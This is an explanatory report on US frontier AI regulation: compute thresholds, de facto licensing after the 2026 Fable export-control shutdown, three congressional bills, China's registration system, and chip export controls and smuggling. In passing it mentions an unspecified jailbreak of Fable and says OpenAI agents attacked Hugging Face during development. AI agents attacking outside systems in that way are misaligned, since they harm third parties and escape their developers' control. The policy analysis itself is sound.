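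These strengths make a compute threshold useful for selecting models for closer examination. It works much less well as proof that models below it are safe. The harm from a mistake also depends on the duty. Wrongly including a harmless model wastes some staff time if the developer only has to publish a report, but it could stop useful work if the model is banned or faces a long wait for approval. Such restrictions would also give developers much more reason to stay just under the threshold.

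### Other ways to draw the line

Legislators have tried or considered several alternatives.

| Basis | When the developer knows the result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Misses efficient models |
| Spending on training | Before training, approximately | Depends on prices and accounting choices |
| Company revenue | Once a year | Misses well-funded companies with few sales |
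| Tested abilities | During or after training | Testers may fail to find an ability |
| Number of users | After release | Misses models used only inside the company |

As chips improve, a fixed sum buys more operations, so a spending threshold allows more compute over time, while a fixed compute threshold becomes cheaper to cross. If the price of computation fell by 30% a year, the $140 million run would cost about $48 million after three years. A bill in Michigan would apply to any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model, according to the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. An earlier version of New York's law also covered some smaller models that cost at least $5 million, to catch distillation.

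A revenue test spares small companies and applies to those that can afford compliance staff. But a company's sales are not directly related to how dangerous its models are. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product. If such a company trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, it would escape California's framework requirement and its penalties. A rule that covers everything large companies do has a different advantage, because it can reach internal models and experiments that never become products.

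Tests of a model's abilities come closest to measuring what regulators care about. A law could require extra safeguards for any model that gives an amateur substantial help with a pathogen, whatever it cost to train. But the results come too late to govern training, and testers can miss an ability that users later bring out with better prompts or tools. A company also has a financial interest in a reassuring result, so the law would need to specify the tests and who may run them.

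*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which influenced SB 53, called compute the most attractive cost-based measure but recommended combining it with others. It also expressed scepticism about relying on company size alone. The EU comes closer to this advice than the three states, because the Commission can designate a capable model that used little compute. In the states, a company with ample revenue and a dangerous model has no duties under these laws if the training run stayed below 10^26 operations.

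Governments can also revise the thresholds. The Commission must amend its threshold when technical progress makes that necessary, and California's Department of Technology must report annually, starting in 2027, on whether the state's definitions still fit. Governments can raise a threshold to keep the number of regulated models manageable as computing gets cheaper, or lower it to keep a given ability covered as better algorithms achieve it with less compute.

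*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* examined a threshold that covers every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest training run so far. It forecast that this threshold would capture 14 to 16 new models a year until 2028. That would keep a regulator's workload predictable, but the rules would stop covering a model once competitors trained much larger ones, even though the model could do as much harm as before.

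## Does a company need permission to train or release a frontier model?

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can take the licence away. The disclosure laws that California, New York and Illinois later passed do not require a licence, and neither does any federal statute. Since June 2026, however, the largest developers have had good reason to wait for the government's approval.

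Altman suggested that computing power could be a first cut-off, but preferred one based on a model's abilities, such as helping to create new biological agents. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified at the same hearing, wanted to build on existing agencies instead.

Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, led the subcommittee and published a framework that September. It would require developers of advanced general-purpose models to register with an independent oversight body. To get a licence, they would have to test models before deployment, manage the risks and report accidents. Blumenthal told a hearing that he hoped Congress would pass licensing rules, according to the news item *Sen. Blumenthal hopes to pass AI legislation by year's end*.

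Congress never voted on the framework. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how federal officials then came to worry about overregulation and opposed the states' attempts to regulate frontier AI. Altman also changed position, telling another Senate committee in May 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead. Blumenthal and Hawley tried again that year with their Energy Department bill, which would keep a model out of use until its developer complied, but Congress has not passed that either.

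### A voluntary review

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it was giving its Mythos model only to selected organizations because of the model's hacking abilities. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates a "remarkable shift" in Washington to this announcement. For months before that, the administration had dismissed the national-security risks of AI and concentrated on overriding state safety laws.

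On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) reproduces in full. It told several agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities within 60 days. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with three parts:

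- A developer could ask whether a model it was building would be covered.
- It could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
- It could choose those partners together with the government.

The state laws use training compute to decide which models they cover, while the order uses a model's score on a classified test, which a developer cannot work out in advance. The order also covers only cyber abilities, so a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would fall outside it.

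Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. Under another clause, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. Section 3(c) does not forbid officials to use powers they hold under other laws, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of them.

### The Fable shutdown

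After Trump signed the order, Anthropic released Fable 5, a commercial version of its Mythos 5 model with strong safeguards against misuse. The framework did not exist yet, so there was no review to go through. In the newsletter Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, reconstructed what happened next. Within days, officials learned of a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards, and demanded that Anthropic withdraw Fable. Anthropic did not withdraw it, and on 12 June the government imposed export controls on both models.

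Ball could not establish which officials acted in the dispute, how serious the jailbreak was, how precisely they had explained their concern, or why Anthropic refused. Mills (2026) reports in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* that the Commerce Department used an "is-informed letter". The department can use such a letter to tell one company that it needs an export licence for a particular item, without first writing a public rule.

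The controls applied to everyone who was not a "US person", a category that covers citizens, permanent residents and some refugees. American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, so a French engineer working in Boston counted as a foreign user. Blocking foreign internet addresses would therefore not have satisfied the controls. Anthropic had no way to check its users' immigration status, and it may not know who many of them are, because they reach its models through other companies' products.

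Anthropic therefore withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans, even though the order concerned exports. Ball adds that, by some accounts, the company also had to suspend internal use, and so possibly research, because some of its employees are foreigners.

A partial release followed on 26 June, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. OpenAI first offered its GPT-5.6 model as a limited preview. Other developers may have learned to be careful, though a company might also limit a release for its own reasons, as Anthropic had done with Mythos in April.

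### A framework nobody outside can read

The deadline for the voluntary framework was 1 August. Three days later Senator Kirsten Gillibrand and other Democrats asked the White House to explain its "current policy and approach to limiting access to advanced AI models", according to MLex's *US Senate Democrats ask White House for clarity on AI model assessment* (2026). The administration completed a framework that month but did not publish it.

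The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered, who was allowed to see it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A start-up that wants to know whether it must take part can only ask the officials who run the process. The NRC, by contrast, publishes the number of grams of plutonium at which each of its rules applies.

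On 29 September the administration and leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI in general), a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027. The commitments concern how a company supervises itself and are not a licence for any particular model.

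### Is this licensing?

Ball called the June order a de facto licensing regime when Trump signed it, and Conner's title uses the same term. After the shutdown, Ball wrote that a frontier developer in practice needs "an explicit green light from the government". Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) say in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalize the administration's current approach.

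The label is based on the penalty for not waiting. A developer that skips the voluntary review can lose a product worldwide within days, and after June every developer knew this. A prudent company will therefore ask first, even if no law requires it to.

The arrangement still gives AI developers few of the benefits of a licence. A company applying to the NRC knows which documents to submit and on what grounds the agency may refuse. AI developers have no published standard to meet and no guarantee that officials who approve a model will not intervene later. The pressure is greatest on American companies that run their models on their own servers, where one letter can stop a service. It is weaker on developers that publish their weights, since American export rules generally do not cover software that anyone may download, and it does not reach Chinese developers.

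The Fable episode alone is weak evidence of a general rule, because it may have been a dispute with one disliked company. Anthropic was already in court with the Pentagon, and Ball considers it a political enemy of the administration. But the administration then wrote a framework for reviewing models, which suggests more than hostility toward Anthropic. "De facto licensing" describes the release of a model fairly well for the few largest American developers, though an American company can still begin a training run of any size without asking permission.

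### Legal doubts

It is unclear whether Fable's users received an export. Someone who uses a chatbot gets text, while the weights stay on the company's computers. The Commerce Department has advised for years that letting foreigners use software over the internet is not an export of that software if they cannot download it. On that reading, letting foreigners use Fable did not export its weights. The government could answer that some of the model's replies might contain controlled technical information, but that would more easily justify restricting those replies than restricting the whole model.

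A company would have trouble getting a court to decide the question. Congress exempted most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 from the ordinary rules for challenging federal agencies, so a company would be left with mainly constitutional claims. To win a lawsuit over Fable on the free-speech grounds that Judge Lin accepted in the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic would need evidence that officials were retaliating, and the jailbreak gives officials another explanation for their actions. A federal appeals court held in 2000 that computer source code is protected speech, but the law is unsettled on whether a file of weights is speech.

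The controls lasted only 18 days, which left little time for litigation. The voluntary framework is even harder to challenge in court, because a company that waits for approval has received no order that a judge could strike down.

Some people who fear dangerous models may like this flexibility. In October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objected that the bill would arguably make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it already was. Officials can now act fast partly because few rules bind them, and almost any statute that protected companies from arbitrary orders would also slow justified ones.

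### Three bills

By early December, members of Congress had proposed three substantial bills on frontier AI. According to Hashim and colleagues, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
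| Sponsors | Representatives Jacobs and Beyer (Democrats) and Maloy (Republican) | Senator Schiff (Democrat) | Representative Trahan (Democrat) |
| Who tests | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organizations | Independent organizations |
| Permission to release | The model must meet federal standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block it | The developer needs approval for each advanced model | Not needed, but the government can block a dangerous model |
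| Reach before release | Tests before internal use, and possible limits on the pace of development | The licence applies at release | Emergency orders can stop development or internal use (July text) |

**The SAFE AI Act** goes furthest. Its regulator, CAISI, could make a company set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on what it puts into developing them. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The Act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm other people.

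The sponsors published an outline on 19 November and, according to Targeted News Service, a discussion draft on 2 December. Jacobs described the power to stop a model as targeted, for "serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text.

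**The MONITOR Act** is the only one of the three that creates a full licensing system. In September, Schiff had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that the law should require every AI developer to have independent monitors inside the company.

**The FRONTIER Act** leaves the most discretion to companies and sets no binding federal safety standards. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the first version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in July with Trahan as co-leader. That version would have overridden state laws on frontier AI. Trahan's revised bill would not, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

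The July version shows how a government could stop a model without licensing every release. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) sets out three tiers of developers.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who starts training a model above 10^26 operations | Report on each new model and on serious incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Also publish and follow a safety framework, with a yearly audit |
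| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Also hire a licensed verifier to assess risks continuously |

The verifier would judge whether, given a company's precautions, a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. If it concluded that a catastrophe was imminent, it would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, sale or internal use for 45 days on a preliminary finding. A final order would need a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing and then go to court. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day for each violation.

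The June controls on Fable came with none of these protections. The July text would also have made its procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk, so the Commerce Department could not have used an export letter for that purpose. It is doubtful that the jailbreak would have met the test. The bill defines a catastrophe as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and officials never published evidence of danger on that scale.

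### Who should do the testing?

Under the July text, a very large developer would hire the verifier that judges it. This creates a conflict of interest, so the bill would require Congress's auditors to report every year on whether verifiers were independent of the AI industry. Government evaluators would avoid that conflict but could fall behind the companies in pay and expertise.

In June, OpenAI proposed a weaker check, a compulsory test before a model's release that could not block the release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's proposal, argues that such a requirement is binding only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every release. It adds that because there are only about five frontier developers, government testing might be faster and more independent than building a new industry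 of private assessors.

A LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, makes a similar complaint about the July bill and predicts an "unprepared, underpowered office". It also notes that the new regulator could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, and so could not respond to more efficient training.

### When would the bills take effect?

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 and any bill it has not passed by then lapses, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce theirs. The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures would start after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem. Even if the new Congress passed the bill on its first day, which is unrealistic, those measures would not begin until July 2028. The July version of the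 FRONTIER Act gave the regulator 180 days to write its main rules, so they would be due in July 2027 if that bill passed equally quickly.

For now, the US government reviews frontier models before release only through the informal system, which the next president could abandon without Congress's approval.

### China's registration system

China already requires something close to a licence for public AI services. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must assess the security of any generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilize people, then register it with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. Companies wait for the regulator to accept this registration, which officials call a filing, before opening a chatbot to the public. By March 2025 it had accepted 346 services.

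A technical standard from 2024 required companies to test for 31 risks, including subversion of state power, discrimination and breach of privacy, using a bank of at least 2,000 questions. In a sample of 1,000 questions, at least 90% of the answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of the questions on a forbidden list and no more than 5% of those on a permitted list. The permitted list included questions about China's political system and history, so a company could not pass by making its model avoid every sensitive subject.

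The registration rules exempt research and services not offered to the public in mainland China, so a Chinese developer can train a model of any size, use it internally or sell it only abroad without registering it. The tests concentrate on political and social content and give little information about whether a model could escape its developer's control or help someone build a weapon.

China's developers have stayed close behind the American ones despite review before release, which counts against the claim that such review must cripple an industry. Their experience is weaker evidence about a licence aimed at catastrophic risk, because finding out whether a model can plan a cyberattack takes much longer than checking a thousand chatbot answers.

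### The drug regulator comparison

Ball explained the Fable affair by imagining a country with a large pharmaceutical industry and no drug regulator. A company warns that its new cancer drug cures patients at one dose and kills them at a slightly higher one, so it restricts sales. The government offers a voluntary safety review. The company has done its own studies, so it skips the review and puts the drug on the market. A few patients are hospitalized, and the government bans the drug indefinitely. Within weeks, the country has gone from almost no control to control that experts find incomprehensibly strict.

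Ball values the fact that the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) rules also bind the regulator, though he says he is not calling for an FDA for AI. The FDA's statute lists the reasons it may refuse a drug. The agency has to explain a refusal in writing, and the company can appeal, first within the agency and eventually in court. In June, by contrast, White House officials with little time or technical background had to judge how severe a jailbreak was in a model made by a company they distrusted.

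The drug comparison makes the government look better in one way, because Ball's imaginary drug injures people, whereas he does not report that the jailbreak hurt anyone. It also makes the company look better, because a patient who takes a risky drug mostly endangers himself, while someone who uses an AI model to attack a hospital's computers endangers people who did not agree to the risk.

Ball thinks Anthropic should have known to be cautious, whatever the order said. A reader replied that this was hard to turn into advice. Anthropic had already briefed the NSA and the Pentagon, and officials might have approved Fable and still turned against the company once somebody found a jailbreak. A proper licence would help here, because a company that met the published conditions could cite them in its defence.

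### What a licence could prevent, and what it would cost

The best argument for licensing is that some harms cannot be undone or compensated. Refusing a license could prevent such harms, while a fine afterward does little.

How much it prevents depends on whether the reviewers find the danger. In the earlier invented example, a delay cost $4 billion and testing removed a 1% chance of a $1 trillion accident, an expected saving of $10 billion. Suppose a government review takes as long but catches only a share *d* of such dangers:

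expected saving = *d* × 1% × $1 trillion = *d* × $10 billion

The review is worth doing only if *d* is above 40%. A weak regulator could therefore be worse than none, and it might also reassure people about models it had barely examined.

Delay is the most predictable drawback of requiring permission. The FDA aims to review most new drugs within about ten months of accepting an application. Frontier developers release several models a year, so a review that long would often end after the developer had already replaced the model. The 30 days in Trump's order are more realistic, but one OpenAI tester found some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities only after two months of work. A regulator could shorten reviews by focusing on what changed since the previous model, but it might miss an ability that appeared unexpectedly.

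Licensing also lets officials favour some companies over others. An established developer can afford the paperwork and knows the reviewers, which is one reason critics distrust companies that call for licensing. Concern about political abuse has grown since June. Weeks before the government shut down Anthropic's models, Trump's adviser David Sacks had said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as capable as Mythos and praised its broad release. The two cases differ because officials acted against Fable over a specific jailbreak, but without published criteria, outsiders cannot tell how much that difference mattered.

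A statute would reduce this danger but not remove it. Trump dismissed a member of the NRC in 2025, even though Congress had designed the agency to be independent. Ball proposes a solution that draws on the work of the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. Under his proposal, elected officials would decide how much catastrophic risk the public should tolerate, and competing private organizations, under public supervision, would make the technical judgments. The independent verifiers in the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts are close to this idea, though a verifier that competes for clients has a reason to be lenient.

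### Models that never reach the public

A licence required only at release does not cover what a company does with a model before then. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during development, so a release review would not have stopped them. Such a licence could also make the problem worse. If a developer had to wait a long time to sell a model but could use it internally right away, it would have more reason to keep its strongest model to itself and use it to build the next one.

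In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others in asking Senate leaders for more examination of models before both internal and external deployment (ARI, 2026). The SAFE AI Act would require such examination. Inspectors would need access to a company's most valuable secrets, and the company would be delayed at the stage when it feels the most pressure from its rivals.

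A license for the training run would apply even earlier, but the regulator would have to decide before anyone knew what the model could do. The NRC avoids this problem because the properties of plutonium are known before a company applies to hold it. Drug law handles similar uncertainty in stages. A company can develop a compound in the laboratory without the FDA's approval, but it must submit its plans 30 days before the first human trial, and the agency can halt the trial. The closest equivalent for AI would be a check on a partly trained model before the developer connects it to the internet or lets it work on the company's own code.

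## What do export controls on AI chips restrict?

American export controls limit who may have advanced AI chips abroad, but set no conditions on how developers at home use them. A company in Texas can buy 100,000 of Nvidia's fastest processors without federal permission, but it needs a licence to send one of them to China, and a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison. Export controls are the part of American AI law closest to nuclear licensing, because they forbid an action until an authority permits it.

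### From a chip to a licence decision

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the export controls on AI chips. Exporters first check its list of controlled products, which covers advanced processors and the computers that contain them. The list also applies to many chips that foreign factories make with American technology, including the Nvidia chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan.

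The exporter then checks the destination and the customer. The rules are strictest for countries under an American arms embargo, including China. Since 2023 a data centre in Malaysia has counted as Chinese if its owner is headquartered in China. The bureau also keeps an Entity List of organizations that need a licence for goods others can buy freely, and it can require a licence for a particular customer or product by sending a company an "is-informed letter". If the sale needs a licence, officials review the application either case by case or under a "presumption of denial", which means they will almost certainly refuse.

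The product list uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works on. Many chips run about twice as fast when the numbers are half as long, so multiplying speed by bit length gives a similar score at either length. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its score is 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800, which is more than three times the main control threshold of 4,800.

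| Chip | Trillions of 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,400 | Below 4,800 |
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 5,000 | Just above 4,800 |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 989 | 15,800 | Above 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | 20,900 | Just below 21,000, a limit added in 2026 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 2,250 | 36,000 | Above 21,000 |

### Chips designed to fit the rules

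The first version of the rule, in October 2022, covered a chip only if it reached 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to work together, so officials expected slow connections to make a chip much less useful. Nvidia cut the connection speed to 400 gigabytes per second and legally sold the modified chips, the A800 and H800, to China. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

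In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the connection test, which brought both chips under control. It also extended the licence requirement to more than 40 other countries and added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 now needs a licence for China if its density is 5.92 or more. Without the density rule, a buyer could have combined many small, efficient chips that each had a TPP under 4,800. The H100 measures 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19.

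Nvidia then designed the H20, with a density of about 2.9. It is slow at arithmetic but has fast memory, which makes it better for running models than for training them. Chips suited to running models became more valuable as developers built reasoning models, which do much of their computation when people use them. The government began requiring licences for the H20 in April 2025, then said in July that it would grant them. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from the licensed sales.

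Exporters can use a published threshold to determine exactly whether a chip is restricted, but engineers can also use it to design chips that fall just below the limit. The NRC's plutonium categories have the same weakness, though plutonium can't be redesigned to avoid them the way a chip can.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published a rule that sorted countries into tiers and would have extended chip licensing to almost the whole world.

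| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan | Few limits |
| 2 | Most others, including India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates | A basic limit of 790 million TPP per country for 2025–2027 |
| 3 | China, Russia and others under an arms embargo | Presumption of denial |

The quantity limit of 790 million was equivalent to about 50,000 H100 chips, which score 15,800 each. It added up different chips much as the NRC's formula adds up uranium and plutonium. Data-centre operators could obtain more chips by meeting security standards and reporting regularly to the American government.

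The rule also included the first American export control on model weights. It covered unpublished models trained with at least 10^26 operations, with exceptions for companies from allied countries. Anyone could still publish weights, and no developer needed a licence to train a model.

The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule, including its control on model weights, and would not enforce it. Nvidia had opposed the rule, and officials said it would burden companies and damage relations with dozens of countries.

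### Selling the H200 to China

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in return for a 25% fee to the government, according to JD Supra, a legal news service. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the change into effect on 15 January. Officials now review applications case by case if a chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X meet these limits, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips do not.

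The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American customer's order or use factory capacity that American buyers need. Total shipments of the product to China may not exceed half of what the exporter has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test a sample of the chips before they are shipped. The Chinese customer must screen remote users of the chips, and the application must list those from China and six other countries, including Russia and Iran.

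Testing chips in the United States also helps the government collect the fee. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but chips from Taiwan that pass through an American laboratory are imported first, and imports can be taxed. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) explains that the government introduced a tariff on chips with the same performance thresholds alongside the rule.

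The quantity limit is generous. If Nvidia had sold a million H200s in the United States, it could apply to send 500,000 to China. Those 500,000 chips would have a combined TPP of 7.9 billion, ten times the basic limit that the Diffusion Rule set for India over three years.

Chinese companies did not necessarily want the chips. Roy (2026) noted in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* that Trump's adviser David Sacks had said China was "rejecting" the H200. Chinese officials had already discouraged purchases of weaker Nvidia chips, partly to create demand for domestic ones.

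### The defence bill

The Export Control Reform Act lets the bureau change these rules without first asking for public comment. The January rule took effect the day it was published. Congress is now trying to write part of the policy into law, which would make it harder for any president to reverse.

The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported on 9 December that the House's final version of the annual defence bill contained three measures on chips. Congress had not yet passed the bill but was likely to within days.

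- The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months.
- The Chip Security Act is aimed at smuggling and would require ways to check where exported chips are.
- The Match Act concerns the machines that make chips, such as those from the Dutch company ASML.

*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the H200 is a generation older than Blackwell and that, as of early December, Washington still allowed H200 sales case by case. Existing rules already include a presumption that officials will refuse to license Blackwell chips for China, so the AI Overwatch Act would mainly prevent a further relaxation.

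In 2025 Nvidia led a lobbying campaign that removed a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, from that year's defence bill. The campaign is good evidence that a company acting in its commercial interest can defeat a specific control, though Nvidia also had White House support. The new measures have done better because the smuggling scandal turned senators from both parties against the company.

### How many chips do smugglers move?

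Nobody knows how many AI chips are smuggled into China despite export controls. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand there in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle estimate. By comparison, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires a plutonium plant to investigate an inventory discrepancy of a few hundred grams.

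Smugglers often buy chips through countries to which they can be exported without a licence. In 2025 a Singaporean company could generally buy H100s without one if it was not Chinese-owned and the seller had no reason to suspect that the chips would go on to China. The Center for a New American Security found that the Commerce Department had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia.

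Prosecutors have brought several cases over illegal chip exports. On the day Trump announced that the government would allow H200 sales to China with a licence and a fee, the Justice Department announced that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s to China.

A much larger case concerns servers made by Super Micro Computer, an American company. Prosecutors brought charges in March 2026 and expanded them on 8 December, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). They allege that a Super Micro co-founder, a sales manager and a Chinese businessman diverted servers to China for customers that included Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, and that some of the customers had ties to the Chinese military. The co-founder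 is awaiting trial and the other two men are at large. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

*Chinese missile parts supplier, Megaspeed linked in $2.5B Nvidia server smuggling case* (Viviani, 2026) puts the value of the case at $2.5 billion. Assuming each chip cost $50,000, including its share of the server, that is 50,000 chips. A single developer with all of them could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about two months if they were as fast as H100s.

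According to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026), the conspirators allegedly showed American inspectors "dummy" servers after shipping the real ones to China. To guard against similar deception, IAEA inspectors weigh and sample uranium, because a container's label and appearance prove little about its contents. Inspectors could similarly test servers by switching them on and having them perform a calculation.

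### What Nvidia knew

Congress has focused on Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed. Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, had a relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to her. American officials suspect her of spying for China, which he disputes.

On 1 December, House members questioned Jensen Huang in private for 11 hours. Huang said in his prepared statement that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. Representative Gregory Meeks, quoted in *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026), said that by the end of the day Huang had accepted that some Nvidia chips had been diverted there. The committee's Republicans reported that Huang did not know or could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, or why the sales stopped.

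Two days later Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". He said that Nvidia had complied with export controls and had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them. Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, reported that a Justice Department official said the same day that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. The charges that followed five days later were against other people.

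Huang also explained why the company might not know. Nvidia sells chips to computer manufacturers, which sell servers to cloud companies, which rent them to users. He told senators that these users are "not my customers". This is a fair description of the trade, but the law leaves a gap, because no American database records who holds each advanced chip after its first sale, although one does record who holds plutonium.

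It is hard to explain why the government did not use its legal power to stop Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed. Gioino reports that Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. It says that Megaspeed was not then on the Entity List and that Nvidia had received no is-informed letter about the company. A year later, the Commerce Department used such a letter to stop Anthropic's Fable model within days of its release. Officials may have stayed quiet about Megaspeed to protect an investigation.

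### What nuclear suppliers ask for in return

Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group also restrict exports, but they attach different conditions.

| | Nuclear exports | AI chip exports to China |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives assurances | The buyer's government | The exporter, partly on the customer's behalf |
| Main assurances | No explosives, safeguards, physical protection, consent to resale | No harm to American supply, security at the site, screening of remote users |
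| Checks after delivery | IAEA accounting and inspection | Occasional American checks |
| Duties on similar activity at home | Licences, accounting and guards | None under the chip rules |

Countries accept the nuclear conditions because they get something in return. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the non-profit Longview Philanthropy, told CyberScoop in 2023 that most states are enthusiastic about the IAEA because "they're in it for the carrots", such as help with radiotherapy and power plants. In the same article, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security suggested a similar bargain for AI, in which countries that accepted controls on chips and data centres would get easier access to powerful models for peaceful uses.

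The Diffusion Rule moved some way towards this by offering more chips to operators that accepted security standards. The 2026 rule also has security conditions, but none about the safety of the models that a buyer trains. For example, the chip rules do not require a Chinese developer with licensed H200s to test whether its model could help people design pathogens.

In January the bureau said it aimed to maintain American "technological superiority". After the Senate hearing, a White House spokesman told Newsweek that "America's most advanced chips must go to U.S. SI innovators" (SI is the administration's abbreviation for "super intelligence"). Nuclear suppliers have national interests too, and the five recognized weapon states keep their own bombs. But these countries also regulate nuclear material at home, where an accident or theft would hurt their own citizens.

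Supporters of chip controls argue that a lead over China is itself good for safety because it gives American developers time to be careful. Export controls can provide that time, as AI Frontiers points out, and the policy question is how a country uses it. No chip rule requires developers to use it for safety. They may not feel able to, since their closest rivals are often other American companies, and a ban on sales to China does not widen the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic, for example.

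### Have the controls slowed Chinese developers?

The best evidence that export controls have constrained Chinese AI developers comes from the developers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was bans on advanced chips and had never been money. In February 2025, DeepSeek temporarily stopped accepting new payments from software developers because it was short of servers. That August, the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had delayed a model after failing to train it on chips from Huawei, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia. Smuggling is further evidence, since people would not risk prison to supply chips that buyers could easily replace.

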